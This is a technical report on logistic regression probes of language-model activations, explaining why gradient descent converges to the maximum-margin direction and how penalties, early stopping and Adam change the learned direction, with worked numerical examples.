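# Logistic regression probes and the maximum-margin separating plane: what the learned direction does and does not tell you

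## What a linear probe is and what it measures

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of a neural network, usually to find out whether that activity carries information about some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is true or a request is harmful. The network stays fixed while the probe is trained. Many probes use logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the network's internal state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The weights form a vector perpendicular to the plane that separates the two classes, and researchers often interpret this vector as the direction in which the network represents the property. That interpretation can be wrong even when the probe classifies almost every example correctly.

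### From a text to a point in space

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and after each layer the model has a list of numbers for every token, called an activation. The length of this list depends on the model. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) gives 4,096 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 32 layers, and 3,584 for Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model with 28. A list of d numbers specifies a point in a space of d dimensions, just as two coordinates specify a point on a map.

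Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so a 50-token prompt produces 50 × 32 = 1,600 activations, one per token at each layer. Training a probe requires choosing among them or combining them. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a layer from the middle of the model and, in their simplest probe, average the scores over all the prompt's tokens. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), Yoo and Skapars instead average the activations at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using only the tokens of the model's response. For a linear probe, averaging the activations gives the same result as averaging the scores over the same tokens.

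Training a probe also requires labels. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains the method through work by Bürger and colleagues, who ran true and false statements through a model, collected the activations from its intermediate layers and trained a classifier to predict which statements were true. The approach comes from neuroscience, where researchers apply linear classifiers to brain scans. Researchers can read a network's activations exactly, while a brain scanner averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons at a time. Labels may also come from another model. Yoo and Skapars had GPT-4o sort responses into honest, deceptive and ambiguous, then discarded the ambiguous ones. The two classes should differ as little as possible apart from the concept of interest, because training favors any difference that predicts the label.

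### The logistic model and its plane

Write x for an activation, w for a vector of weights of the same length, and b for a single number, the bias. The probe first computes a score, w·x + b, where w·x is the sum of the products w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d. It then converts the score into a probability that x belongs to the positive class:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

A score of zero gives p = 0.5. Large positive scores give probabilities near 1, and large negative scores give probabilities near 0.

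Training needs a measure of error, and logistic regression uses the log loss, for which "cross-entropy" is another name. For an example with label y, which is either 1 or 0, it is

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

so a positive example costs −ln p and a negative one costs −ln(1 − p). A probe that has no idea, with p = 0.5, pays 0.69 per example. One that gives 99% to the wrong class pays 4.6. Training averages this loss over all the examples and adjusts w and b step by step to lower it, without touching the network's own weights. The loss is a convex function of w and b, which means that training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

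The probability equals 0.5 exactly where w·x + b = 0. The points that satisfy this equation form a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in more than three. This report calls all of them separating planes. The vector w is perpendicular to the separating plane. To see why, take any two points u and v on the plane. Then w·u + b = 0 and w·v + b = 0, and subtracting one equation from the other gives w·(u − v) = 0. So w is perpendicular to u − v, which can point in any direction within the plane.

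The distance from the plane follows in one more step. Start at the point on the plane nearest to x and walk a distance t along w to reach x. Each unit of distance in that direction raises the score by |w|, the length of w, and the walk began at a score of zero. The score at x is therefore t|w|, which gives

t = (w·x + b)/|w|

This distance has a sign: positive on the side of the plane to which w points, negative on the other.

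Suppose a probe in two dimensions has w = (3, 4) and b = −10, and the activation is x = (2, 1.5). The score is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1.5 − 10 = 2, so p = 1/(1 + exp(−2)) ≈ 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if the true label is 1 and 2.13 if it is 0. The length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so x is 2/5 = 0.4 from the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10. Moving x a distance of 0.4 in the direction opposite to the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) gives (1.76, 1.18), which is on the line because 3 × 1.76 + 4 × 1.18 = 10.

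Doubling both w and b gives w = (6, 8) and b = −20. The line stays where it was and x is still 0.4 away from it, but the score rises to 4 and the probability to 0.98. The length of w controls how steeply the probability changes across the plane, while the direction of w alone fixes the plane's tilt. When some plane separates the training data without error, training lengthens w and gradually turns the plane towards the maximum-margin plane, which is the error-free plane farthest from its nearest examples.

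### Comparing directions and scoring probes

A simpler way than logistic regression to get a direction from labelled activations is to subtract the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) uses this difference of means, also called the mass-mean direction, as a deliberately low-complexity probe for whether a sentence is grammatical. The difference of means ignores how the activations scatter around their averages. The covariance matrix records that scatter. For every pair of coordinates, it holds the average product of their deviations from the mean, and a large positive entry means the two coordinates tend to rise and fall together. With 4,096 coordinates, the matrix has nearly 17 million entries.

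Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, w·v/(|w||v|), which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. If the class means in the example above were (3, 2) and (1, 1), their difference would be (2, 1), and its cosine with w = (3, 4) would be 0.89, an angle of about 27 degrees. Despite this angle, both directions would sort the examples in roughly the same way. In spaces of several thousand dimensions, even a modest cosine is notable, because two random directions almost always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

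Probes are usually judged by held-out accuracy, the share of examples not used in training that they classify correctly. Accuracy can mislead when one class is much larger than the other. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), the test set paired exam questions with 500 correct and 1,499 incorrect candidate answers, so a classifier that called every answer incorrect would have been 75% accurate. The paper therefore reports AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A direction in the model's hidden states reached 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the probability the model assigned to the answer.

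AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so neither b nor the length of w affects it. The result also depends on which pairs of examples the researcher compares. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which probes for whether a model's answer will be correct, points out that a probe can do well across questions just by recognising which ones are hard. Comparing two answers to the same question prevents this, because the question's difficulty is the same for both.

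### Where probes come from and who uses them

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the name and the basic procedure. Alain and Bengio attached linear classifiers to many layers of image-recognition networks, one per layer, trained each classifier on the network's own task and compared their errors. They likened the probes to thermometers placed at different points. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, a probe on the raw input was wrong on 99% of validation images. The error fell almost steadily with depth, to 31% at the last layer they probed.

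A probe measures how easily a linear classifier can use the information in a layer, not how much information is there. This is why probe accuracy can rise from one layer to the next, even though a layer can only pass on or lose information about the image. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes the same distinction between information that is present and information that is linearly decodable. Alain and Bengio also found that, on a small task with handwritten digits, probes on a network with random, untrained weights cut the error from 8% to 2%, so some of a probe's success may not come from what the network has learned.

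Ten years later, probes run in commercial products. Because the model already computes its activations, a linear probe adds little more than one dot product per token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for Anthropic's Claude models that starts from the logistic formula above and applies it at every token. Its training data has one label, harmful or harmless, for each whole exchange. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which uses more computation and combines the probe with a separate classifier. Over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, and Anthropic puts the extra computation at roughly 1% for a larger model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes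 the same arrangement for cyberattacks, with a probe on the activations as the first stage. For this purpose the scores have to rank harmful exchanges above harmless ones, which they can do even if nobody knows what w means.

Research on how models represent concepts relies much more on w. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained six probes at each layer of OLMo-2 1B, an open model whose activations have 2,048 numbers. Each probe separated sentences about one moral theme, such as care or loyalty, from neutral sentences of matching length, syntax and topic. Reblitz-Richardson then scaled each weight vector to length one and treated it as the direction of its theme. The average cosine between these directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts, and Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model keeps the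 moral themes distinct but related.

That conclusion depends on the angles between weight vectors, and each probe had 2,049 parameters fitted to only 64 training sentences. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the accuracy may be robust while the direction is noisy, and checks for this by retraining every probe on 200 resampled training sets. A direction counts as stable if its average cosine with the original exceeds 0.8. This check measures how much each direction varies with the sample of those sentences, but not whether a different fitting method, or sentence pairs written differently, would have rotated all six vectors in the same way.

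### Three claims that a successful probe may support

The weakest claim is that the activations predict the label. Held-out accuracy or AUROC directly supports this, at least for data like the test set. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) uses "represented" in this sense, to mean that a linear classifier trained on labelled data can recover the information from the hidden states. Its probe on Qwen3.8 27B sorted words into three levels of spoken emphasis with 66.7% accuracy, partly from information that was missing from the model's answers when it was prompted for it.

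Saying that the weight vector is the concept's direction is a stronger claim, because it assumes that the concept has one. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) formulate it by writing an activation as a sum of vectors, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, one for each concept present. The concept's direction would then be the vector that its presence adds. But the log loss rewards any weights that separate the classes, and has no term that pulls w towards that vector. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* reports a case where very different directions worked about equally well. Its probes sorted a medical model's failures into three kinds with 51.2% accuracy, and "contrastive" vectors, which are directions taken from differences between groups of activations,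 reached 51.5%. The cosines between the two sets of directions were only 0.23 to 0.54.

High probe accuracy does not even show that the network has organised its activations around the concept. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) built a small network whose inputs depended on just two underlying numbers. With random weights and no training, a linear readout recovered both numbers almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide. In a much wider version, the two numbers accounted for only about 20% of the variation in the untrained network's activations, but 99% after training with a penalty on large weights. The linear readout was nearly perfect in both cases, so its accuracy did not distinguish the trained network from the untrained one.

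The strongest claim is that the network uses the direction, meaning that later layers depend on it and a change along it would change the output. No score on a fixed set of activations can establish this, because the probe is not part of the network, and the network may ignore the information the probe picks up. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues that the appropriate test is to intervene, for example by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the network runs. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that, in several settings with Qwen3 14B, a linear map recovered a member's parent category with reasonable accuracy, but the directions it found had only weak control over the words the model then predicted.

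## How logistic regression arrives at the maximum-margin plane

When many planes separate the same training examples, the direction of w depends on which one training produces. The log loss has no term for the margin, but when the classes are linearly separable, gradient descent, the step-by-step method usually used to minimise this loss, turns w towards the direction perpendicular to the maximum-margin plane. This happens because of how each example's influence on w shrinks as the fit improves.

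### How each example pulls on the weights

The gradient of the loss is the vector of its slopes with respect to the weights, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats. For a single example the gradient has two factors. The slope of the log loss with respect to the score works out to p − y, and the slope of the score w·x + b with respect to w is x. The gradient is therefore (p − y)x, and a step of size η changes w by

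η(y − p)x

Each training example changes w in proportion to the difference between its label and the predicted probability p. The activation x = (2, 1.5) from earlier had p = 0.88, so the step adds 0.12ηx to w if the label is 1 and subtracts 0.88ηx, more than seven times as much, if the label is 0.

To simplify the math, we leave out the bias b for now, so every plane passes through the origin. We also multiply the activation of every negative example by −1 and call the result z, with z = x for positive examples. The probe then classifies an example from either class correctly when w·z is positive. The example's loss becomes ln(1 + exp(−w·z)), and its pull on w becomes (1 − q)z, where q is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. For an example well on the correct side, 1 − q is almost exactly exp(−w·z). The pull is 0.0067z when w·z is 5 and 0.000045z when w·z is 10.

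### Overlapping and separable classes

Gradient descent stops changing w when the examples' pulls on it cancel. Suppose there are four examples in one dimension, all with x = 1, three of them positive and one negative. If p is the predicted probability of the positive class, the three positive examples pull w up with a total strength of 3(1 − p), and the negative one pulls it down with strength p. These are equal at p = 0.75, where w = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. A larger w would reduce the total loss on the positive examples by less than it increased the loss on the negative one.

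The same happens in many dimensions when the classes overlap. Every direction then puts some example on the wrong side, so the loss grows without limit as w gets longer. Ji and Telgarsky (2018) show in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* that the loss in this case has a single minimum, at a finite w, and that gradient descent converges to it. Every example affects where that minimum lies, however far it is from the plane.

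With the one negative example removed, the loss per example is ln(1 + exp(−w)), which is 0.29 at w = 1.10 and 0.0067 at w = 5. The loss keeps falling as w grows but never reaches zero, so no finite w minimizes it.

If a data set is separable, some vector v makes v·z positive for every example. The total pull on w is the sum of the terms (1 − q)z, and its dot product with v is a sum of positive numbers, so the pull is never zero at any finite w. As gradient descent continues, |w| grows without limit and the loss approaches zero, but the direction w/|w| can still settle.

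Vardi (2022) points out in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that there may be infinitely many separating directions, and scaling w up along any of them brings the loss toward zero, so the loss alone does not determine which direction is learned. Suppose there are three positive examples in two dimensions at (1, 2), (3, −1) and (10, 0), and three negative ones at the mirror images (−1, −2), (−3, 1) and (−10, 0). An example and its mirror image have the same z, so only three values of z matter. Every direction between about −27 and 72 degrees from the first axis separates these six points.

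Ji and Telgarsky also cover data that mix the two cases, such as two round clouds of points that touch at the origin. One part of w then settles at a finite value that depends on the examples no plane can separate. The rest of w grows without limit in the maximum-margin direction of the remaining examples.

### The theorem

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved which direction gradient descent selects. Their theorem has four conditions. A plane through the origin separates the data; the loss decreases smoothly towards zero with an exponential tail, as the log loss does; the step size is fixed and below a threshold that depends on the data; and training minimises the loss alone, with no penalty on the weights. The starting weights can be anything. After t steps the weights are then

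w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the vector that minimises |w|² subject to w·z ≥ 1 for every example. The remainder ρ(t) grows no faster than ln ln t, and for almost all data sets it stays bounded. The first term eventually dwarfs it, so the direction of w(t) converges to that of ŵ.

The vector ŵ is perpendicular to the maximum-margin plane. Distance from the plane is the score divided by |w|, so if the smallest score is exactly 1, the margin is 1/|w|, and the shortest such w gives the largest margin. A hard-margin support vector machine finds this w directly. Logistic regression arrives at the same plane even though its training objective doesn't explicitly maximise the margin, an effect known as implicit bias.

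*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) shows that gradient descent also converges to the maximum-margin direction with constant steps above the earlier limit on step size, even though the loss can then rise and fall during training.

### Why the nearest examples decide the limit

The proof begins with the fact that every score w·z grows without bound, because the total loss goes to zero only if the loss on every example does. After enough steps, each example's weight in the gradient is therefore close to exp(−w·z). If the direction of w settles, all the scores grow in proportion to |w|, and so do the differences between them.

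The coefficients depend exponentially on those differences. In the six-point data set, ŵ is (3/7, 2/7), which gives a score of 1 to both (1, 2) and (3, −1), and 30/7 ≈ 4.3 to (10, 0). Once w is ten times as long as ŵ, the scores are 10, 10 and 43, and the coefficient on the third point is about 10¹⁴ times smaller than on the other two. From then on, each update is practically a sum of the nearest examples, each multiplied by a positive number. The total of these updates grows without limit while the starting weights stay fixed, so the direction of w approaches the direction of such a sum.

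This is also what the support vector machine requires of its solution. Its optimality conditions, called the KKT conditions after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, are

ŵ = α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + … + αₙzₙ

with no α below zero, and with each example either at a score of exactly 1 or having α = 0. The examples with a positive α are support vectors. Since the problem is convex, any vector that meets these conditions is the solution. The limit of gradient descent, scaled so that its smallest score is 1, meets them.

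The logarithmic growth comes from the same exponential. If the score s of a nearest example grows at a rate proportional to exp(−s), then s grows like ln t and the loss, which is close to exp(−s), falls like 1/t. This argument assumes that the direction converges. Soudry and colleagues prove that it does by substituting ŵ ln t + ρ(t) for the weights in the update rule. The growth of the first term cancels the main part of the gradient, and the remainder has a finite sum except in certain degenerate cases.

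Reaching the maximum-margin direction depends on how fast the loss falls. If it fell like 1/s instead of exponentially, the pulls would fall like 1/s², and (10, 0) would keep pulling with about 1/18 of the strength of the nearest points however long w became. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) prove in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that losses with polynomial tails like this one do not in general lead to the maximum-margin direction, but that a broad family of losses with faster-falling tails does lead to it.

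### A few borderline examples fix the direction

For the six points, setting both nearest scores to 1 gives the equations w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 and 3w₁ − w₂ = 1, whose solution is ŵ = (3/7, 2/7), about 34 degrees from the first axis. This vector equals 9/49 × (1, 2) + 4/49 × (3, −1), so the weights α, counting each point and its mirror image together, are 9/49, 4/49 and 0. The length of ŵ is √13/7, which makes the margin 7/√13 ≈ 1.94.

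The difference of means gives a different direction from the maximum-margin one. The positive examples average (14/3, 1/3) and the negative examples average (−14/3, −1/3), so the difference lies only about 4 degrees from the first axis. This direction also separates all six points, but with a smaller margin of 1.14.

If gradient descent starts with w at zero, every example has p = 0.5 and therefore the same weight in the first update. With classes of equal size, this update moves w exactly along the difference of means, and the far point (10, 0) dominates it. The score of that point then rises quickly and its weight shrinks. The point (1, 2) is now nearest to the plane, and because it lies at 63 degrees, it turns w upwards. w keeps turning until (3, −1), which lies at −18 degrees, is equally near the plane and the two points' combined contribution to the update lies along w.

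Moving the third point from (10, 0) to (20, 0), along with its mirror image, reduces the angle of the difference of means to about 2 degrees. ŵ does not change, because the third point has α = 0 and still lies well outside the margin. Moving (1, 2) only one unit, to (1, 3), turns ŵ from 34 degrees to 27. Moving it to (1, 1) instead produces one of the rare degenerate cases in which the remainder may keep growing, because (3, −1) then lies exactly at the margin but has α = 0.

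The direction of a probe trained to this limit depends on the few texts whose activations lie closest to the other class. Hundreds of clear examples may have no effect on it as long as they stay outside the margin. The texts nearest the plane may well be ambiguous or mislabelled, so keeping or removing them can change the direction more than adding many easy examples. When Yoo and Skapars removed the ambiguous responses from their deception data, they may have removed some of the examples that would have determined the plane. The difference of means has the opposite weakness, because every example counts equally towards it, including extreme ones far from the plane.

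### How slowly the direction settles

With a small fixed step size, the loss falls in proportion to 1/t, while the distance between w/|w| and its limit falls only in proportion to 1/ln t for almost all data sets. Soudry and colleagues show that these rates are essentially the best possible. Squaring t doubles ln t, so halving the distance requires roughly squaring the number of steps. Going from a thousand steps to a million about halves it, and halving it again takes a trillion steps.

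The remainder ρ(t) usually settles at a fixed vector r when the support vectors span the space, as (1, 2) and (3, −1) do in the six-point example. This vector satisfies η exp(−r·z) = α for each support vector. If training starts from w = 0, averages the loss over the examples and uses a step size of 0.1, then η is 0.1/3, because the six points give three distinct values of z, and r is about (−0.50, −0.60). We can then calculate the weights after a million steps as ŵ ln t + r, without running the training.

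| Steps | Average loss | Angle of w from the first axis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 4° |
| 10 | 0.17 | 15° |
| 100 | 0.027 | 25° |
| 1,000 | 0.0027 | 29° |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000027 | 32° |
| Limit | 0 | 34° |

All six points are on the correct side from the first step, so training accuracy is 100% in every row while the direction turns by 30 degrees. Between a thousand and a million steps, the loss falls by a factor of a thousand, but the angle between the direction and its limit shrinks only from about 4.6 to 2.0 degrees. So a loss curve that looks flat is weak evidence that the direction has stopped moving.

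The held-out loss can mislead in the other direction by rising while the plane improves. As |w| grows, the classifier becomes more confident in its wrong answer for any example on the wrong side of the limiting plane, so the loss on that example grows like ln t. Soudry and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained an image-recognition network, to which their theorem does not strictly apply. Between 50 and 4,000 passes through the data, the network's error on validation images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while its loss on them more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18. They recommend monitoring the error rate instead.

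Whether the slow rate matters depends on how precise the direction has to be. In the table, the cosine between w and its limit is already 0.99 after 100 steps. *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) studies this early phase for the closely related exponential loss. In its simulations, the cosine levelled off long before |w| stopped growing appreciably. The paper's proof guarantees much less. For activations scaled to a length of at most 1 and a margin of γ, it typically covers cosines only up to about √γ, which is 0.2 for a margin of 0.04. A probe may therefore get close to the maximum-margin direction quickly, but theory does not guarantee this for every data set.

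Other step sizes change the rates. Nacson and colleagues show that dividing each step by the size of the gradient, which compensates for the gradient shrinking during training, brings the margin to its maximum at a rate of ln t/√t for the exponential loss. Going from a thousand to a million steps then shrinks the bound on the shortfall about sixteenfold instead of twofold. *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent* (Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) describes a faster rate for the loss as well, 1/T² for a training run of T steps, using a step size that grows in proportion to T, though the loss does not fall steadily during the run.

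### What the intercept changes

Most probes have a bias b, but the theorem as stated does not include one. The usual remedy is to append a 1 to every activation, so that b becomes one more weight. The theorem then holds in the enlarged space, but the vector that gradient descent approaches there minimises |w|² + b², whereas a support vector machine with a bias minimises |w|² alone. Soudry and colleagues point out that the two solutions are not the same in general.

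In the six-point data set, the two planes coincide because the mirror symmetry makes b = 0 the best choice for both. If all six points move up by 3 along the second axis, their relative positions stay the same, so the true maximum-margin plane moves up with them. Its w is still (3/7, 2/7), but its b is now −6/7, so |w|² + b² = 13/49 + 36/49 = 1. The choice w = (5/7, 1/7) with b = −3/7 also gives every example a score of at least 1 on its own side, and it reduces |w|² + b² to its minimum of 5/7. Gradient descent with an appended 1 therefore approaches a direction of 11 degrees instead of 34.

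The difference arises because a plane far from the origin needs a large b, and the enlarged problem minimises a length that includes b. In this example, subtracting the average activation before training restores the symmetry and removes the difference. Without centring, two probes trained on the same activations can converge to different directions simply because their origins differ.

### A penalty that shrinks to zero

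The same plane can also be derived by an older argument that doesn't involve gradient descent. Adding a penalty λ|w|² to the loss, with λ positive, discourages long weight vectors, so there is a finite best w even for separable data. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie proved in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* that the direction of this best w converges to the maximum-margin direction as λ shrinks to zero.

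As λ shrinks, the best w grows without limit, because only large scores bring the loss near zero. We can therefore compare directions by their losses when w is very long. Suppose one direction has margin m₁, another has a smaller margin m₂, and w has length L in both cases. In the first direction, each of the n examples has a loss of at most about exp(−Lm₁), so the total is at most about n exp(−Lm₁). In the second, the example nearest the plane alone has a loss of about exp(−Lm₂). This is exp(L(m₁ − m₂)) times as large as exp(−Lm₁), and that factor exceeds n once L is large enough. From that length on, the direction with the larger margin has the lower total loss.

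For the six points, the maximum-margin direction has a margin of 1.94, and the difference-of-means direction has a margin of 1.14. When the weight vector has length 10, the loss of the nearest example is already about 3,000 times smaller in the maximum-margin direction. The total loss over six examples is at most six times the loss of the nearest one, so the maximum-margin direction also has the lower total loss.

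*A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) extends the result to a model with an unpenalized intercept b. As λ goes to zero, both the direction of w and the position of the plane converge to those of the support vector machine with an ordinary intercept. Penalizing only w therefore avoids the distortion from appending a 1 to each example, but only in the limit. At any fixed positive λ, the best w is finite, examples beyond the margin still affect it, and its direction generally differs from the maximum-margin one.

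## Why real probes often stop at a different plane

The theorem of Soudry and colleagues describes gradient descent that runs forever on separable data with no penalty on the weights. Researchers rarely train probes that way. They usually penalise long weight vectors, stop after a limited number of steps or use a different optimiser, and each of these choices changes the direction of w. With only a few hundred activations and thousands of coordinates, much of the direction also depends on which examples happened to be sampled.

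### A fixed penalty keeps every example involved

A quadratic penalty adds (λ/2)|w|² to the average loss. Its slope is λw, so the best w is the one at which the penalty balances the average pull of the examples:

λw = average of (1 − q)z

As before, z is an activation with its sign reversed for negative examples, and q is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. Because w is finite, 1 − q is positive for every example, so even easy examples far from the plane keep some influence on the direction.

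With a strong penalty, w is so short that every score is close to zero and every q is close to 1/2. The right-hand side is then half the average of z. If the two classes have equal size, the average of z is half the difference of means, which gives

w ≈ (μ₊ − μ₋)/(4λ)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of the positive and negative examples. Classes of unequal size give the same direction too, provided that the probe has a bias and the penalty does not apply to it. The bias then brings every p to the share of positive examples, π, and the remaining pull on w is π(1 − π)(μ₊ − μ₋).

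For the six points from the previous section, solving the balance equation numerically gives these directions:

| Penalty λ | Average loss | Angle of w from the first axis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.65 | 4° |
| 10 | 0.46 | 8° |
| 1 | 0.24 | 19° |
| 0.1 | 0.063 | 26° |
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 29° |
| 0.001 | 0.0016 | 30° |
| Limit as λ shrinks to 0 | 0 | 34° |

Changing the penalty strength λ rotates w between the difference of means, at 4 degrees, and the maximum-margin direction, at 34 degrees. The probe in every row classifies all six points correctly, so training accuracy can't help choose λ.

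Many researchers never choose λ. Scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, applies a quadratic penalty by default. With its default setting, C = 1, it minimises the summed loss plus |w|²/2, which corresponds to λ = 1/n for n examples. For the six points, λ is then 1/6 and the angle is about 25 degrees. Because λ shrinks as the data set grows, adding examples changes the direction through both the new activations and the weaker penalty.

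Stopping early has a similar effect to a penalty, because gradient descent from zero also starts in the direction of the difference of means and turns towards the maximum-margin direction. The two paths differ, though, so the final loss does not determine the direction, even for a known data set. In the earlier example, the average loss after 100 steps was 0.027 and the angle was 25 degrees, while a penalty of λ = 0.03 gives almost the same loss, 0.026, at an angle of 28 degrees.

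### Penalty strength, accuracy and stability

*RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of fitting a probe on six language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The six data sets cover sentiment, sarcasm, hate speech and several kinds of factual claim. Gao, Zhu and colleagues trained a separate probe on the last token's activation at every layer. Their own method tries 100 values of the penalty strength λ, from 10,000/n down to 0.01/n, and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on a validation set. They compared it with a fixed λ of 1/n and with the plain difference of means, among other methods.

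The stability score is the average absolute cosine between the probe directions from 20 refits, each with a random 20% of the training data removed. The accuracies below are averages over all layers, models and data sets, and the stability figures are medians over 18 combinations of model and data set.

| Method | Test accuracy | Stability of direction |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned penalty | 81.9% | 0.90 |
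| Fixed penalty, λ = 1/n | 78.3% | 0.81 |
| Difference of means | 74.7% | 0.99 |

The tuned penalty was more accurate than the fixed one and had a higher stability score in 15 of the 18 combinations. The difference of means barely changed when data were removed, but it was the least accurate of the three. A stable direction can still be inaccurate, because averaging the same data in the same way reproduces the same error.

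The gain from tuning depended heavily on the data set. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy at the best layer on hate speech rose from 69.8% with the fixed penalty to 77.0% with the tuned one. On simple statements about cities, both methods exceeded 99%. At such high accuracy, many values of λ can tie on the validation set, and the rule for breaking ties determines the direction. Gao and colleagues test the strongest penalty first and replace it only if a weaker one is strictly better, so ties go to the stronger penalty, which pulls w towards the difference of means. A researcher who tested the values in the opposite order could report the same accuracy for a different direction.

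These results do not show how stability changes with λ, because Gao and colleagues chose λ for accuracy and did not report stability across the whole range of penalties on real activations. Any two of their refits also shared about 80% of their training examples, so a stability of 0.90 is weak evidence of the stability that an entirely new sample would give.

### Adam measures the margin differently

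Adding a quadratic penalty to the loss gives it a single minimum, so every optimiser that converges reaches the same w. Without a penalty, or when training stops early, the choice of optimiser affects the direction. Many neural-network researchers use Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately. It changes weight k by

−η m_k/(√v_k + ε)

where m_k is a running average of that weight's gradient, v_k is a running average of the squared gradient, and ε is a small stability constant that prevents division by zero.

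If the gradient changes slowly, m_k is close to the gradient and √v_k to its absolute value, so their ratio is close to 1 or −1. When ε is negligible, Adam therefore moves every weight by about η, however large or small its gradient. Gradient descent moves weights in proportion to their gradients. Suppose there is a positive example at (2, 1) and a negative one at (−2, −1). Starting from zero, gradient descent keeps w along (2, 1), at 27 degrees from the first axis, whereas Adam increases both weights equally and ends at 45 degrees.

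The general result uses the max-norm, |w|∞, the largest absolute value of any weight. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that when Adam is run without ε, the smallest value of w·z/|w|∞ over the examples approaches its largest possible value. Their theorem assumes that each step uses the whole data set and that the step size shrinks suitably over time. With a good schedule, the gap to that largest value after t steps falls roughly like t^(−1/3), much faster than the 1/ln t rate of plain gradient descent.

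The two kinds of margin give the same plane for the six points, but they can give very different planes in high dimensions. With one positive example z and one negative example −z, gradient descent gives a w that points along z, while Adam gives a w whose coordinates have the same signs as z's but are all equal in size. If z's coordinates come from a normal distribution centred on zero, the cosine between the two vectors is about 0.80, or an angle of 37 degrees. The cosine is lower if a few coordinates are much larger than the rest. The max-norm also depends on the coordinate axes. Rotating all the activations would rotate the Euclidean maximum-margin plane with them, but it could lead Adam to a different plane relative to the data.

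In practice ε is positive, and PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, sets it to 10⁻⁸ by default. Once the gradients fall far below ε, the denominator is nearly constant and Adam behaves like gradient descent, so the direction of w eventually converges to the Euclidean maximum-margin one. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculated how long this takes. If the step size shrinks like 1/√t, the updates start to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps proportional to (ln(1/ε))². The direction of w approaches the Euclidean solution much later, after a number of steps that grows like a power of 1/ε. For ε = 10⁻⁸, ln(1/ε) is about 18 and 1/ε is 100 million.

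The delay arises because w is already long when the updates become gradient-like. The gradients shrink to ε only once the scores reach about ln(1/ε), and |w| grows in proportion to the scores. Turning such a long vector requires moving it a total distance comparable to its length, but from then on w moves only logarithmically, as in ordinary gradient descent. In simulations with 64 examples in 128 dimensions and ε = 10⁻¹¹, Fan and Szepesvári found that about 83% of the gap in Euclidean margin remained after the updates had become strongly gradient-like. A probe trained for a few thousand steps with full-batch Adam may therefore stay close to the max-norm plane throughout. The proof covers only shrinking step sizes, and Fan and Szepesvári leave constant ones to future work.

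Batch size also affects which direction Adam converges to. In *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) studied Adam with one example per step and no ε. In this setting, v_k averages the squared gradients of individual examples, whereas full-batch Adam averages the gradients before squaring them. Each example's gradient is a multiple of its activation. If each activation's coordinates all have the same absolute value, v_k is the same for every weight, so dividing by √v_k doesn't change the direction of the step. Baek and colleagues proved that on such data, per-sample Adam converges to the Euclidean maximum-margin direction, while full-batch Adam still converges to the max-norm one.

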